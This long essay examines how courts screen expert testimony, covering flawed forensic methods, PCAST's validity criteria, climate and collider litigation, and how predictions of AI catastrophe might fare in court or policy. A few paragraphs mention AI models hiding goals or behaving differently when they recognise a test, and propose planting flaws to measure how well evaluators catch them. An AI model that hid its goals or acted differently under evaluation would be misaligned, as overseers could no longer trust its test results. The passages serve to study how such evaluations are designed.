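For much of the twentieth century, judges let forensic examiners link defendants to crimes without asking how often the examiners were wrong. DNA testing exposed the problem by clearing convicted people, 342 of them by 2016, according to *Forensic Science in Criminal Courts* (2016), a report by the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST). Many of those cleared had gone to prison partly because of faulty forensic testimony.

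The National Research Council had already reviewed the field in 2009. Its main conclusion was that no forensic method except DNA analysis had been rigorously shown to link evidence to one person or object consistently and with a high degree of certainty. The National Academies' *Reference Guide on Forensic Feature Comparison Evidence* (2025), another chapter of the federal judges' manual, repeats that conclusion.

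### Bite marks

Bite-mark examiners claimed that everyone's teeth are unique and that skin records their pattern well enough to identify the biter. One examiner told a Michigan court that the defendant was the only person in the world who could have bitten the victim. DNA testing later excluded the defendant as the source of the samples taken from her body.

The leading case on bite-mark evidence was *People v. Marx*, decided in California in 1975. The court avoided the *Frye* test, reasoning that the test was meant for scientific claims that jurors had to take on faith. By 1992 bite-mark evidence had appeared in 193 reported cases, and courts in 35 states had accepted it. In 1988 West Virginia's supreme court took judicial notice that bite-mark evidence was reliable, so prosecutors no longer had to prove its reliability. The court relied on a Wisconsin case against Robert Lee Stinson, whom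 DNA evidence exonerated in 2009.

In 2015 the bite-mark examiners' own professional board showed 100 injuries to 39 certified examiners and asked whether each was a human bite mark and, if so, whether it had distinct tooth marks. They agreed unanimously on four. By the end of the questions, at least 90 per cent still agreed on only eight. The exercise did not test whether they could match a bite to a suspect. In the few studies that did test this, PCAST found that false-positive rates were typically above 10 per cent.

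### Microscopic hair comparison

Hair examiners compared two hairs under a microscope to judge whether they could have come from the same person. They had no agreed standard for how many features had to match, and courts generally accepted their training and experience in place of one.

In 2002 FBI scientists used mitochondrial DNA to check some of their laboratory's old cases. Of 80 pairs of hairs that examiners had found indistinguishable, nine (11 per cent) came from different people. The true figure could be higher, because relatives on the mother's side share mitochondrial DNA and the test cannot tell their hairs apart.

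The FBI and the Justice Department then reviewed what examiners had told juries in more than 3,000 cases. The first results, released in 2015, showed that FBI examiners had made scientifically invalid claims in more than 95 per cent of the trials where prosecutors used their testimony against the defendant. An examiner could be right that two hairs looked alike and still mislead the jury about how much that proved, so the figure doesn't measure how many matches were wrong. But some were. Santae Tribble spent 28 years in prison after FBI analysts confused his hair with a dog's.

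### Arson indicators

Arson investigators claimed they could tell from burn damage whether someone had set a fire deliberately. They thought fine cracks in window glass meant a fire had burned unusually fast, and that irregular burns on a floor showed where someone had poured petrol. Courts accepted these rules because investigators had seen so many fires. But investigators usually arrived after the fire was out and seldom had another way to learn its cause, so they had little chance to find out when they were wrong.

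In 1991 prosecutors in Jacksonville, Florida, were preparing to try Gerald Lewis for a house fire that had killed six people. Fire experts furnished a similar house on the same street and lit a sofa without petrol. Within about five minutes the whole room was burning, a stage called flashover, and the floor later showed the patterns that investigators had blamed on a poured liquid. Prosecutors dropped the case. Other experiments showed that the cracks in glass came from cold water hitting a hot window.

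In a 2005 exercise, instructors let two rooms burn for about two minutes after flashover, then asked 53 investigators which quarter of each room the fire had started in. For each room, only three investigators chose the correct quarter, while random guessing would have produced about 13 correct answers.

This research came too late for Cameron Todd Willingham, whom Texas executed in 2004 for a 1991 fire that killed his three daughters. In 2009 a fire scientist hired by the state's forensic science commission concluded that the evidence could not support the original finding of arson.

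### Matching bullets to guns

Firearms examiners compare the tiny marks that guns leave on bullets and cartridge cases. They can rule out many guns by features such as the number of grooves in the barrel. They also make the more ambitious claim that a bullet came from one particular gun, and some told juries that it came from that gun "to the exclusion of all other firearms in the world".

This claim assumes that random imperfections make every gun's marks unique, but that assumption has no statistical basis. The Association of Firearm and Tool Mark Examiners (AFTE) allows its members to declare a match when two sets of marks show "sufficient agreement", but leaves each examiner to decide how much is sufficient. Courts relied heavily on the method's age. In 2004 the Fifth Circuit defended it on the grounds that courts there had recognised it for decades.

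In two rounds of a testing programme that began in 1978, 5.3 and 13.6 per cent of laboratories misidentified firearms evidence. In later tests, examiners gave wrong answers only 1.4 per cent of the time, but those tests may have been too easy. The president of the main testing company has acknowledged that its customers prefer easy tests. When auditors rechecked 283 of the Detroit police laboratory's firearms cases in 2008, they found false matches or false exclusions in 10 per cent of them.

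### What PCAST meant by foundational validity

PCAST said a forensic method has foundational validity if empirical studies have shown it to be "repeatable, reproducible, and accurate", at measured levels that suit its intended use. Repeatable means the same examiner reaches the same answer again, and reproducible means other examiners reach it too. Researchers have to test accuracy separately, because examiners can all make the same mistake.

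If a method has clearly specified steps, researchers can test each one. If the important steps happen in an examiner's head, PCAST required more than one group to run a "black-box" study, in which many examiners judge samples whose true source the researchers know. PCAST did not accept experience, certification or agreement among practitioners as a substitute.

It also wanted courts to hear the upper confidence limit on the error rate, because a study with few errors can't measure the rate precisely. These are the false-positive rates in the main studies it considered:

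| Study | Best estimate | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| Fingerprints, FBI | 1 in 604 | 1 in 306 |
| Fingerprints, another crime laboratory | 1 in 24 | 1 in 18 |
| Firearms, Ames Laboratory | 1 in 66 | 1 in 46 |
| Firearms, Miami-Dade police | 1 in 48 | 1 in 19 |

PCAST found fingerprint comparison valid, though less accurate than many jurors would expect. It did not find firearms comparison valid, because it required at least two suitably designed studies and only the Ames study qualified. Many earlier studies had always included the correct gun among the choices, which made them easier than real cases. PCAST found bite-mark comparison far from valid and advised against spending much money trying to improve it.

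The FBI's 11 per cent figure for hair is not directly comparable with the rates in the table. It is the share of declared matches that were wrong. The firearms rates measure how often examiners who reached a conclusion declared a match when the samples came from different guns.

### How to count "inconclusive"

Firearms examiners can also answer that a comparison is inconclusive. In the Ames study, when the samples came from different guns, examiners gave 1,421 correct exclusions, 22 false matches and 735 inconclusive answers. In the Miami-Dade study there were 188, 4 and 138. The error rate depends greatly on what happens to the inconclusive answers:

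| Treatment of inconclusive answers | Ames | Miami-Dade |
|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | 22 of 1,443 (1.5%) | 4 of 192 (2.1%) |
| Include them, but not as errors | 22 of 2,178 (1.0%) | 4 of 330 (1.2%) |
| Count them as errors | 757 of 2,178 (35%) | 142 of 330 (43%) |

PCAST left inconclusive answers out when it calculated error rates. It imagined a method that gave 990 inconclusive answers and 10 false matches in 1,000 tests. Including the inconclusive answers would produce an error rate of 1 per cent, even though every definite answer was wrong.

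Some researchers would go further and count inconclusive answers as errors. In real cases a bullet may be too damaged to support any conclusion, but researchers usually design test samples to contain enough information for a correct exclusion. An examiner who answers "inconclusive" to every hard question in a test, but is bolder at work, will also look more accurate than he is. Still, telling a jury that examiners wrongly incriminate people 35 per cent of the time would be misleading, since an examiner who answers "inconclusive" has not said that the suspect's gun fired the bullet. The National Academies note that when medical tests give inconclusive results, the Food and Drug Administration has researchers report two rates, one counting all of those results as positive and the other counting them all as negative. A court could ask for both rates too.

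### The forensic community's reply

Prosecutors and forensic laboratories objected to PCAST's report. The National District Attorneys Association called PCAST's criteria for a good study "arbitrarily defined" and pointed out that none of PCAST's members did firearms casework. The association also argued that methods based on experience did not need validation studies. The FBI said that PCAST had overlooked studies that met its own criteria.

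Benjamin Kaminar, writing for Texas prosecutors, made a better argument, that the real error rate may be lower because accredited laboratories normally have a second examiner check the work, which the studies did not allow. If two examiners each made a false match once in 66 comparisons, and their mistakes were independent, both would be wrong only about once in 4,400. But their mistakes are unlikely to be independent, because two guns that leave unusually similar marks could fool both examiners, and the second may know what the first decided. Measuring the real error rate would require testing the whole procedure, including the second check.

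In January 2017 PCAST replied that none of the critics who thought a subjective method could be validated without testing had identified another way to validate one. Researchers have since published more firearms studies, though critics object that the participants were volunteers and that many dropped out. In 2021 a federal court in Washington State ruled that it would tell the jury about three studies if an examiner went beyond saying that a gun could not be excluded. The upper limits on the false positive rate in those studies were 1 in 46, 1 in 67 and 1 in 200.

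### Why the courts' tests did not keep these methods out

Under *Frye*, judges usually treated a method as accepted if the people who used it accepted it. Most of these methods were developed in police laboratories, with few scientists involved. Bite-mark examiners, for example, were unlikely to report a problem when asked whether bite-mark comparison worked.

Once a few courts had admitted a method, later judges cited those rulings instead of looking for evidence, and they continued to do so under *Daubert*. In 2021 the Tenth Circuit upheld the admission of handwriting comparison largely because courts had accepted it for so long, even though it fell short on standards, peer review and error rate. The court added that handwriting comparison was not a traditional science. But *Kumho* requires all expert testimony to be reliable, so calling a method "technical" rather than scientific should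 not have excused it from testing.

Many defendants could not afford an expert to challenge the prosecution's. In 1986 an Alabama jury convicted Anthony Ray Hinton of two murders after examiners matched bullets to his mother's revolver. His lawyer wrongly believed the state would pay no more than $1,000 for an expert, and hired a one-eyed engineer who had trouble using the microscope. The Supreme Court ruled in Hinton's favour in 2014 because his lawyer had failed to ask for more money. He was freed the next year, after nearly thirty years on death row, after the state's experts could not link the bullets to the gun.

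Judges have been stricter in civil cases, as Cheng argues, perhaps partly because companies facing lawsuits can usually pay for experts. The court excluded Robert Joiner's experts even though they had several studies of people and animals, while courts admitted bite-mark examiners who had no good evidence that they could identify anyone. Arson testimony also met more resistance in civil court. In 1998 the Eleventh Circuit upheld the exclusion of an insurance company's fire investigator. It rejected an argument by an association of investigators that *Daubert* should not apply because their work was less scientific.

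Appeals courts did not correct many of these mistakes. They usually defer to the trial judge on expert evidence, and they can uphold a conviction despite an error if the other evidence is strong enough.

### Where courts stand on firearms evidence

Judges began to limit firearms testimony in 2005, at first by banning claims of certainty. In 2019, a Washington, D.C., judge went further after hearing from several experts, allowing the examiner to say only that the gun could not be excluded as the source of a cartridge case, according to *Judging Firearms Evidence* (2024). One of the paper's authors testified in the case.

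Maryland's supreme court followed in 2023 in the case of Kobina Abruquah, whose roommate had been shot five times. A police examiner testified, without qualifying the opinion, that the bullets had come from Abruquah's revolver. Chief Justice Fader (2023), in *Kobina Ebo Abruquah v. State of Maryland*, wrote for a 4–3 majority that the studies supported testimony that the marks were consistent or inconsistent with that gun, but that there was an analytical gap between this and testimony that it had fired the bullets. The court ordered a new trial, although a jailhouse informant had testified that Abruquah had confessed.

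Newsday's *Maryland's highest court limits use of ballistics evidence at trials* reports that the court gave considerable weight to examiners' acceptance of the method, but would not rely only on a community "dependent for its livelihood" on it. AFTE replied that the ruling was vague about what counted as unqualified testimony and would limit examiners to saying "consistent with".

That complaint is reasonable, because the phrase can lead jurors to give the evidence too much or too little weight. A juror may hear it as a polite way of saying that the bullets match, or may not realise that a close resemblance is much stronger evidence than a shared calibre. An error rate would be more informative if the study behind it was sound.

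Oregon's appeals court was stricter in 2025. In *State v. Adams*, which concerned cartridge cases found at the scene of a shooting, Egan (2025) reversed the convictions. The state had not shown that AFTE's method was scientifically valid, according to Mealey's *Oregon Appeals Court Finds Firearm Mark Analysis 'Not Scientifically Valid'* (2025). The state had cited AFTE's journal as proof of peer review, but the court called it "a trade publication, meant only for industry insiders", in a passage quoted in Techdirt's *Oregon Appeals Court Says Bullet Cartridge Matching Is Just More Junk Science*. Trellis' *Oregon Court Ruling Questions Reliability of Gun Casing Forensics* reported that the court also thought examiners might reach the same answer by different, unspoken methods, and that the state planned to ask Oregon's supreme court for a review.

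Other courts still admit testimony matching a bullet to a gun. The Fifth and Tenth Circuits upheld firearms testimony in 2022 and 2023, and some federal trial judges let an examiner name a particular gun as long as the examiner doesn't claim certainty. Colorado's supreme court agreed in early 2026 to consider the reliability of this matching in two murder cases, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Colorado Supreme Court accepts cases about reliability of gun-to-bullet matching*.

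*Abruquah* has limits even in Maryland. In August 2025 an appeals court allowed testimony that a single unknown gun could not be excluded as the source of evidence from two crime scenes. In July 2026 an appeals court held that *Abruquah* did not entitle a man convicted before that ruling to a new trial, according to Mealey's *Maryland Appeals Court Finds Abruquah II Toolmark Ruling Doesn't Mandate New Trial* (2026). His lawyer had known that such testimony was in dispute. People convicted on weak forensic evidence may therefore not benefit when courts become stricter.

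### How AI experts could make the same mistakes

Firms that sell safety evaluations to AI companies could end up certifying themselves. Their customers want to pass, so they may prefer easy tests, as crime laboratories did. The firms could set up an association, start a journal and publish a standard, which might not demand much. Three scientists who worked on forensic standards complained that some of those standards only required laboratories to have standards of their own. If one judge accepted an evaluation because the industry used it, other judges could cite that ruling even if nobody had checked how many dangerous models the evaluation missed.

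Researchers could test evaluators by planting hidden flaws in some models and asking them to find the flaws. The error rate would again depend on how inconclusive answers are counted. Suppose evaluators examine 100 flawed models, catch 20, pass 5 as safe and call 75 inconclusive. They have wrongly passed 5 per cent of all the models, which is the figure a company would probably prefer to quote, or 20 per cent of those they reached a conclusion about. They have failed to catch 80 per cent.

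People who worry about AI catastrophe could make the same mistake without any money from AI companies. Researchers who read AI systems' written reasoning and label some of it as scheming would be in much the same position as the bite-mark examiners if they trained together, cited one another and treated their agreement as proof. Their expectations could also affect what they saw. FBI scientists found that fingerprint examiners often changed the features they had marked on a crime-scene print after looking at a suspect's print.

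These researchers could test themselves by labeling transcripts from ordinary models and from models trained to hide a goal, without knowing which were which or how many of each there were. If they often labeled ordinary models as hiding a goal, a court should not trust their labels, even if the researchers were sincere.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Crime laboratories could have tested their methods at any time by firing guns and comparing hairs from known people, without waiting for a rare event. They failed to do so for decades, which was a good reason to doubt their claims of near-perfect accuracy. There is similar reason to doubt AI evaluators who don't test whether they can find planted flaws.

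Unlike a forensic method, the claim that people could not regain control of a far more capable AI system can't be safely tested in advance, so the lack of an error rate doesn't show that its supporters have avoided testing it. But that doesn't make their opinion reliable. When some practitioners worried that excluding bite-mark evidence would make it harder to convict people, PCAST replied that the solution was to develop valid methods, not to admit invalid ones. Researchers can develop valid methods for only some parts of the argument about AI catastrophe.

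A validation study of how well examiners match bullets can stay relevant for years if guns and methods change little, while a study of AI evaluators may be out of date when the next model appears. An AI model may also behave differently if it recognises a test, whereas the marks a gun leaves don't depend on whether it is being tested.

PCAST wrote its criteria for feature-comparison methods, where examiners do the same kind of task thousands of times. It would be a mistake to demand a black-box study of every expert who warns of a new danger. Mario Molina, a PCAST member, had no such study when he warned about the ozone layer in 1974, but he set out chemistry that other scientists could check. An AI researcher who sets out each step of their reasoning gives a court more to examine than one who only reports a strong impression that disaster is likely.

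## Predictions of future harm in court: climate models and collider black holes

Experts who predict a harm that has not yet happened have a harder time testing their methods than forensic examiners, who could have used cases with known answers. Climate scientists have mostly persuaded judges to listen to such predictions, but no court has agreed to decide whether a particle collider could destroy the Earth.

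### How scientists make and check a climate projection

A climate model divides the atmosphere and oceans into a three-dimensional grid and uses the laws of physics to calculate how heat, air and water move between the cells. Some processes, such as cloud formation, are too small for the grid, so modellers approximate them and adjust the approximations to fit observations. They then choose a scenario for future emissions. The result is a projection, an estimate of how much the world will warm if emissions follow that scenario.

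A simplified formula, for carbon dioxide alone, shows two ways a projection can go wrong:

warming = S × log₂(C / C₀)

Here *C₀* is the original concentration of carbon dioxide, *C* is the new one, and *S* is the warming from each doubling. The concentration rose from 280 parts per million before industrialisation to about 383 in 2007. If *S* is 1.8°C, the IPCC's central estimate in 2021 for a gradual doubling, that rise would cause about 0.8°C of warming. A projection can fail because modellers misjudged *S*, which is a mistake about the climate, or because people emitted more or less than the scenario assumed.

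Checking a climate model's predictions against later observations is a better test than running the model on past conditions, because modellers already know what happened in the past and may have adjusted the model to match. After Mount Pinatubo erupted in 1991, James Hansen's team at NASA predicted that the dust and gas would cool the world by about half a degree Celsius, and it soon cooled by roughly that much.

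A 2020 study by Zeke Hausfather and colleagues compared 17 projections of global temperature, from models published between 1970 and 2007, with the warming that followed. Ten were consistent with it, and 14 were after the researchers corrected for differences between the assumed and actual causes of warming, such as emissions. Hansen's best-known projection, from 1988, had overestimated the warming by around 50 per cent, mostly because it assumed more methane and chlorofluorocarbons than there turned out to be. One of Hausfather's co-authors ran the NASA institute that Hansen had once led, but outsiders can repeat the comparison with public data.

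### Hansen's testimony in Vermont

Hansen's work faced a *Daubert* challenge in *Green Mountain Chrysler v. Crombie* (2007). Vermont had adopted California's limits on greenhouse gases from new cars, and carmakers and dealers argued that federal fuel economy law overrode them. *A Closer Look at Green Mountain Chrysler v. Crombie* (Leske, 2012) describes it as the first American case to rule on that question. After a trial without a jury, Judge William Sessions found no conflict between the limits and federal law.

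Vermont called Hansen to explain the danger the rules were meant to address. He testified that the climate could pass a "tipping point", after which large changes would follow with little or no further push. If emissions kept growing, he expected warming of 2 to 3°C and a sea-level rise of several metres as ice sheets broke up. He relied on satellite measurements of shrinking ice and on the Earth's past. About 3.5 million years ago, for example, the world was 2 to 3°C warmer and the sea was 25 metres higher.

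The carmakers accepted Hansen's credentials but said his predictions met none of the Daubert factors. Sessions rejected their objections:

- **Testing.** Nobody had tested the theory in a controlled experiment. Sessions replied that only the predicted disaster could prove it conclusively, and that it would be "ridiculous" to exclude Hansen because it had not happened yet. The climate record and the results of models had to serve as the test.
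- **Error rate.** There was none. Sessions would have expected one for a medical screening test, but thought it difficult to assign one to a prediction about the future of the Earth.
- **Peer review.** Hansen had set out his views on ice sheets in a 2005 essay that was not peer reviewed. A reviewed paper appeared four days after he testified. Sessions thought this showed that he had not formed his opinions for the lawsuit.
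- **General acceptance.** The carmakers' own expert, John Christy, agreed that greenhouse gases had probably caused most of the warming of the previous fifty years. A reviewed article by a group of scientists also said that current knowledge could not rule out a rise of several metres.

The last answer is the weakest. Scientists accepted Hansen's premises, but "cannot rule out" is a much weaker claim than his view that a large rise was virtually certain if emissions kept increasing. The carmakers pointed out that the IPCC projected a rise of only 18 to 59 centimetres. Sessions replied that the IPCC's figure left out the break-up of ice sheets, the main cause of the rise Hansen predicted. Hansen admitted that no model could yet predict when that would happen or how far the sea would rise. Sessions still found no analytical gap, because experts often extrapolate from data and Hansen had several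 past examples.

Sessions also relied on the "liberal thrust" of the federal rules, an idea the Ninth Circuit has since rejected, and on the absence of a jury that might be overawed by an expert. A judge today might be stricter, especially in a jury trial. But Sessions did find that Hansen had sufficient data and a reliable method, as the amended rule requires.

The judge did not find that Hansen was right. The sea has risen by less than 10 centimetres since 2007. The IPCC's 2021 assessment projected a rise of roughly 0.3 to 1 metre by 2100, although it could not rule out about 2 metres. Hansen expected the rise to speed up suddenly, so the slow rise so far does not refute him.

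The carmakers also challenged Barrett Rock, a botanist who testified that warming could eventually drive maple trees out of New England. Rock used two climate models that other scientists had built, one projecting 6°F of warming by 2100 and the other 10°F. Sessions allowed this because experts may rely on other experts' reliable work, and he gave weight mainly to what Rock knew about trees. Russell's use of other people's extinction probabilities failed in Oakland partly because he added no estimate of his own.

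### *Held v. Montana* and later cases

In *Held v. Montana*, sixteen young people challenged a state law that stopped agencies from considering greenhouse gases in environmental reviews. They said the law violated their right under Montana's constitution to "a clean and healthful environment". Judge Kathy Seeley heard the case in June 2023, again without a jury, according to the Montana First Judicial District Court's *Minute Entry for June 15, 2023* (2023). She ruled for the plaintiffs that August.

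*Unpacking the Headline* (Page 2023) counts nearly 1,000 references to climate science in Seeley's opinion. Seeley found all the plaintiffs' scientists credible. She gave no weight to the testimony of Terry Anderson, the state's witness on Montana's contribution to climate change, because it contained errors and lacked support.

*Held* was an easier case than *Green Mountain*. Much of the harm had already begun, including thinner snow on one plaintiff's family ranch, which left less water and grass for the cattle. The state also did not rebut some of the evidence, such as the testimony on public health. The case therefore shows little about how a judge would treat a projection that both sides seriously contested.

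Montana's supreme court affirmed the decision in December 2024, citing "overwhelming scientific evidence" that greenhouse gases are harmful, according to Jones Day's *Montana Supreme Court Holds State Constitution Includes Protections Against Climate Change* (2025). According to its *Synopsis of the Case* (2024), the court struck down the ban but left open whether any particular project needs a greenhouse gas analysis. The vote was six to one. The dissenting justice thought the plaintiffs had no standing, which requires a concrete injury of their own that the court could remedy.

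Federal courts have dismissed similar suits for lack of standing. *Juliana v. United States*, which young plaintiffs filed in 2015, ended in March 2025 without a trial. In October 2025 a federal judge in Montana dismissed another suit, which challenged President Trump's energy orders. After two days of testimony, he found the evidence of climate change overwhelming but concluded that he had no power to grant what the plaintiffs wanted.

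In May 2025 a court in Hamm, Germany, ruled on the probability of a future harm. Saúl Luciano Lliuya, a Peruvian farmer, had sued the energy company RWE because a melting glacier might flood his home. The court accepted that a company could in principle be liable for such a risk. But it dismissed his claim because its experts put the chance of a flood reaching his house at about 1 per cent over 30 years, which the judges considered too low.

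### The climate chapter in the judges' manual

The 31 December 2025 edition of the federal judges' science manual was the first to include a chapter on climate. In January, dozens of state attorneys general objected to the chapter in a letter to the Federal Judicial Center, which produces the manual with the National Academies. The center withdrew the chapter in February. The National Academy of Sciences kept it online until August, according to Scientific American's *National Academy of Sciences pulls climate chapter from judges’ manual* (2026).

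Trump had called the guidance "biased" and "fraudulent" and, according to *National Academies backtracks on disputed climate science chapter, will review process* (Clark, 2026), had threatened the National Academies' funding. The academy's stated reason was that questions about how the chapter was developed called for an independent review. Jessica Wentz and Radley Horton of Columbia University, who wrote the chapter, said that scientists and judges had reviewed it extensively and that it had met the same standards as the rest of the manual.

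Pielke (2026) alleges in *“Behind the Scenes” at the National Academies* that more than 40 per cent of the text in the chapter's sections on extreme weather came, word for word or lightly edited, from a 2020 article led by Michael Burger. Burger directs the Columbia centre where Wentz is a fellow and works with the law firm that represents most of the cities and counties suing oil companies.

If Pielke is right, judges should have been told about the connection, because those sections are about linking particular weather events to climate change, and the parties in these lawsuits may dispute such links. Peer review does not remove that conflict of interest. But neither the accusation nor the chapter's removal after a threat to the academy's funding shows that the science was wrong.

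The review covers the process, according to Law360's *Nat'l Science Org To Review Judiciary's Nixed Climate Chapter*, so even a critical result might not assess the scientific content. The academy does not appear to have announced a result. In late September the House Judiciary Committee published an interim staff report on the chapter and on a programme that teaches judges about climate science. The Environmental Law Institute, where Page worked, runs that programme.

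### The lawsuits against the Large Hadron Collider

The Large Hadron Collider, a 27-kilometre ring under the border of Switzerland and France, smashes protons together at very high energy. Before it started, a few critics feared that it would create microscopic black holes that would grow and swallow the Earth. CERN, the laboratory that runs it, said there was no danger.

*The Black Hole Case* (2009), by the law professor Eric Johnson, describes the lawsuits that followed. A Swiss court dismissed one because CERN's treaty with Switzerland gives it immunity. The European Court of Human Rights refused an emergency request in a short email without giving reasons. In Hawaii, Walter Wagner and Luis Sancho sued to make the American government study the environmental effects of the collider, which it had helped fund. Judge Helen Gillmor ruled in 2008 that American involvement was too limited for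 the law requiring such studies to apply, but she wrote that the debate was "of concern to more than just the physicists".

Two later rulings came slightly closer to the substance. In 2010 Germany's constitutional court refused to hear a complaint, holding that general distrust of the laws of physics could not replace a coherent account of how the damage would occur. The same year, the Ninth Circuit held that Wagner had no standing because his fear of future harm was speculative.

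American courts can sometimes stop an activity before anyone is hurt. In a 1946 case that Johnson cites, a railway wanted to stop a coal company from removing the pillars of coal that held up a mountainside above its track. The trial judge thought a fatal landslide improbable and refused to stop the company. The Sixth Circuit reversed, writing that a court "will not gamble with human life, at whatever odds". But the railway feared a familiar kind of accident, and the trial judge had found that some slipping was probable.

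### Why Johnson thinks expert screening fails

Johnson imagines a case that gets past these obstacles. The plaintiffs seek a preliminary injunction, which would stop the collider until trial. Because the possible harm is so great, they might only have to raise "serious questions" about safety to win one. The hearing could take place within ten days, too soon for any judge to master the physics. Even CERN's John Ellis seemed to doubt that physicists from other fields could follow the main safety paper.

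The judge would therefore need experts, but Johnson thinks that nearly all of them would have a stake in the result. In general, he writes, they are "either afraid for their livelihoods or afraid for their lives". He argues that the Daubert factors do not help:

- The critics' theory could be confirmed only by destroying the planet, while years of safe operation would not prove CERN's.
- CERN's main paper had appeared in a peer-reviewed journal and its critics' papers had not. But physicists had discussed the critics' papers at length online, which served much the same purpose.
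- Most physicists accepted CERN's view, but their own judgement was what the plaintiffs were challenging.

His first point is too strong, because similar collisions already happen in nature when cosmic rays hit stars with at least as much energy as the collider produces. If such collisions could make dangerous black holes, certain dense stars called white dwarfs should not have survived. Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano used eight of these stars in their 2008 safety paper. A court could ask whether the stars had been observed accurately and whether the comparison was fair, without waiting for the collider to start.

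Johnson also shows why a judge can't simply compare costs and benefits. Richard Posner, a federal judge, had valued human extinction at $600 trillion and estimated that an American collider would produce a net loss of $100 million. When Johnson replaced two of Posner's guesses, about the benefits of research and the value of a life, with others that seemed just as reasonable, the loss became a gain of $1.1 billion.

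### Judging the people behind a risk assessment

Johnson's solution is for judges to examine how likely the scientists are to be wrong. He suggests four areas of inquiry:

| What the judge would examine | Johnson's evidence about colliders |
|---|---|
| Whether the theory is too new to trust | Physicists had replaced two earlier safety arguments within about a decade |
| Whether the work contains mistakes | Five of the eight stars depended on one 2007 paper |
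| Whether the group discourages doubt | Ellis called critics "nuts", and CERN had already spent billions |
| Whether the authors have conflicts of interest | Both main papers on black holes came entirely from people with ties to CERN |

Lawyers could question the scientists under oath and obtain internal documents, and courts are better equipped to assess this evidence than equations. Johnson compares this with the inquiry into the loss of the space shuttle *Columbia*, which blamed NASA's culture as much as the foam that damaged the shuttle.

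He also uses a formula from the philosophers Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg. An expert's calculation gives the risk only if the argument behind it is sound, so the full risk is:

P(disaster) = P(disaster if sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster if flawed) × P(flawed)

Suppose physicists calculate a risk of one in a billion. Ord and his colleagues cite evidence that journals retract at least 6.3 of every 100,000 papers in the life sciences, and a court might use this as a rough minimum for the chance that the physicists' argument is flawed. If the risk of disaster given a flawed argument is one in a thousand, the total risk is about 64 times what the physicists calculated, but if it is one in a million, the total hardly changes. The formula therefore shows why a tiny calculated risk may be unreliable, but not how large the real risk is.

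Physicists have made mistakes in this kind of work. One team concluded that an American collider would be safe to run for 500 million years. Adrian Kent, a Cambridge physicist, pointed out that their calculation was consistent with a high chance of destroying the Earth in that time. Another team called a risk below 1 in 5,000 "a comfortable margin", then withdrew that judgement after Kent's criticism. But the figure was an upper limit under one set of assumptions, so Johnson is unfair when he later treats it as a risk the team was happy to take.

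### Objections to Johnson's method

Johnson anticipates the objection that if courts could stop any complicated project because its scientists might be wrong, opponents with frivolous claims could control research. He also accepts that scepticism based on past scientific errors could discredit all of science, including the critics' arguments. He therefore wants judges to look for specific weaknesses, such as a theory that keeps changing.

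A physicist might reply that critics should find the mistake instead of speculating that one exists. Johnson thinks this reply is fair among scientists but not when the public bears the risk.

Johnson doesn't address a problem with the *Columbia* comparison. Investigators looked for a bad culture after a disaster, but many successful projects probably also had tight schedules, loyal staff and impatient managers. Without knowing how often such projects succeed, a judge can't tell how much these signs increase the risk. Chief Justice Rehnquist worried about judges becoming amateur scientists, and Johnson's method could similarly require them to assess psychology without training in it.

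Bias can affect both sides, since someone who has spent years warning about a collider may find it hard to admit a mistake. Evidence of bias is a good reason to ask for an independent assessment, but a biased assessment may still be correct. Johnson himself thought the odds of a disaster were "quite slim" and took no position on whether a judge should stop the collider. It has since run for years without harm.

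### Where claims about AI catastrophe fit

Johnson named artificially intelligent machines among the dangers that might produce the next case of this kind. Claims about AI share some features with each of the others:

| | Climate | Collider | AI catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks against observation | Decades of temperature records | Stars that cosmic rays have hit | Trends in capability, but not loss of control |
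| Official assessment | The IPCC | CERN's own safety panel | The International AI Safety Report, first published in 2025 |
| Experts with a stake | Some, on both sides | Nearly all | Many, on both sides |
| Past examples of the harm | Warm periods and current damage | None | None |

Forecasts of AI capabilities resemble temperature projections, because researchers can check them against what later systems do. A prediction that people will permanently lose control of AI is closer to Hansen's tipping point, but has less support. A lawyer could cite *Green Mountain* to argue that a prediction about the whole world needs no controlled experiment or error rate. The other side would reply that ice sheets have collapsed before, and that Hansen had evidence of those collapses. AI researchers have no such record of past cases, and no evidence comparable to the white dwarfs in the collider dispute.

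Official assessments also give a witness less to rely on for AI than for climate. The IPCC publishes projections with ranges, while the International AI Safety Report, which experts from many countries write for governments, describes the evidence and disagreements about loss of control but gives no agreed probability.

Johnson's reasons for examining people instead of arguments are weaker for AI in general. A judge can follow most of the argument that AI could cause a catastrophe without advanced mathematics, and AI researchers disagree publicly, while CERN's physicists presented a united position. His questions are more useful when a company assesses its own model. As at CERN, the people who write the assessment may be employees, the organization may already have spent billions, and a warning could delay the launch. A court could ask who could have stopped the release and whether anyone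 recorded an objection.

An American AI company would not have CERN's immunity, but someone suing it would still need standing. The Ninth Circuit's ruling against Wagner was unpublished, so it doesn't bind later courts, but a judge could easily apply the same reasoning to a fear of human extinction. A person whom an AI system had already injured could establish standing, though testimony about extinction might then fail the requirement of fit.

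## Whether courtroom standards suit policy on AI risk

Someone who fears an AI catastrophe may have no standing to sue over it, but can still ask a legislature or a government agency to act. Rule 702 doesn't bind either, so policymakers can listen to anyone and have to decide for themselves how much of the courts' caution to copy.

### Why courts screen experts and agencies mostly don't

A trial usually settles a dispute between particular parties about something that has already happened. The losing side can appeal, but it generally can't reopen the case years later because scientists have learned more. Jurors have no scientific staff and hear only the evidence the parties present. In *Importing Daubert to Administrative Agencies Through the Information Quality Act* (2004), the law professor Wendy Wagner adds that judges screen experts early to save time and money, and that limits on private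 contact with outsiders make it hard for judges to get advice.

Agencies employ hundreds of experts and can appoint panels of others. They make rules for the future and can change a rule that turns out badly. They also can't treat waiting as neutral, because leaving an activity unregulated exposes people to whatever risk it carries.

American law sets different standards for lawsuits and regulation. Wagner recounts that Congress passed strong environmental laws in the 1970s because lawsuits had failed to protect people from toxic chemicals. Plaintiffs had to prove that a chemical had harmed them, and scientists knew so little about long-term effects that most defendants escaped liability. The new laws let agencies act on harm they expected.

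### How likely a danger must be before a government acts

Suppose a government is considering a measure against a danger that has a probability *p* of being real. Let *a* be the cost of acting if the danger is not real, and *b* the cost of failing to act if it is. The expected cost of not acting is *p* × *b*, and the expected cost of acting is (1 − *p*) × *a*. Acting is the better choice when the first is larger than the second, which happens when:

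*p* > *a* / (*a* + *b*)

| Which mistake is worse | *a* | *b* | Act if the probability is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| Acting wrongly, by ten to one | 10 | 1 | 91% |
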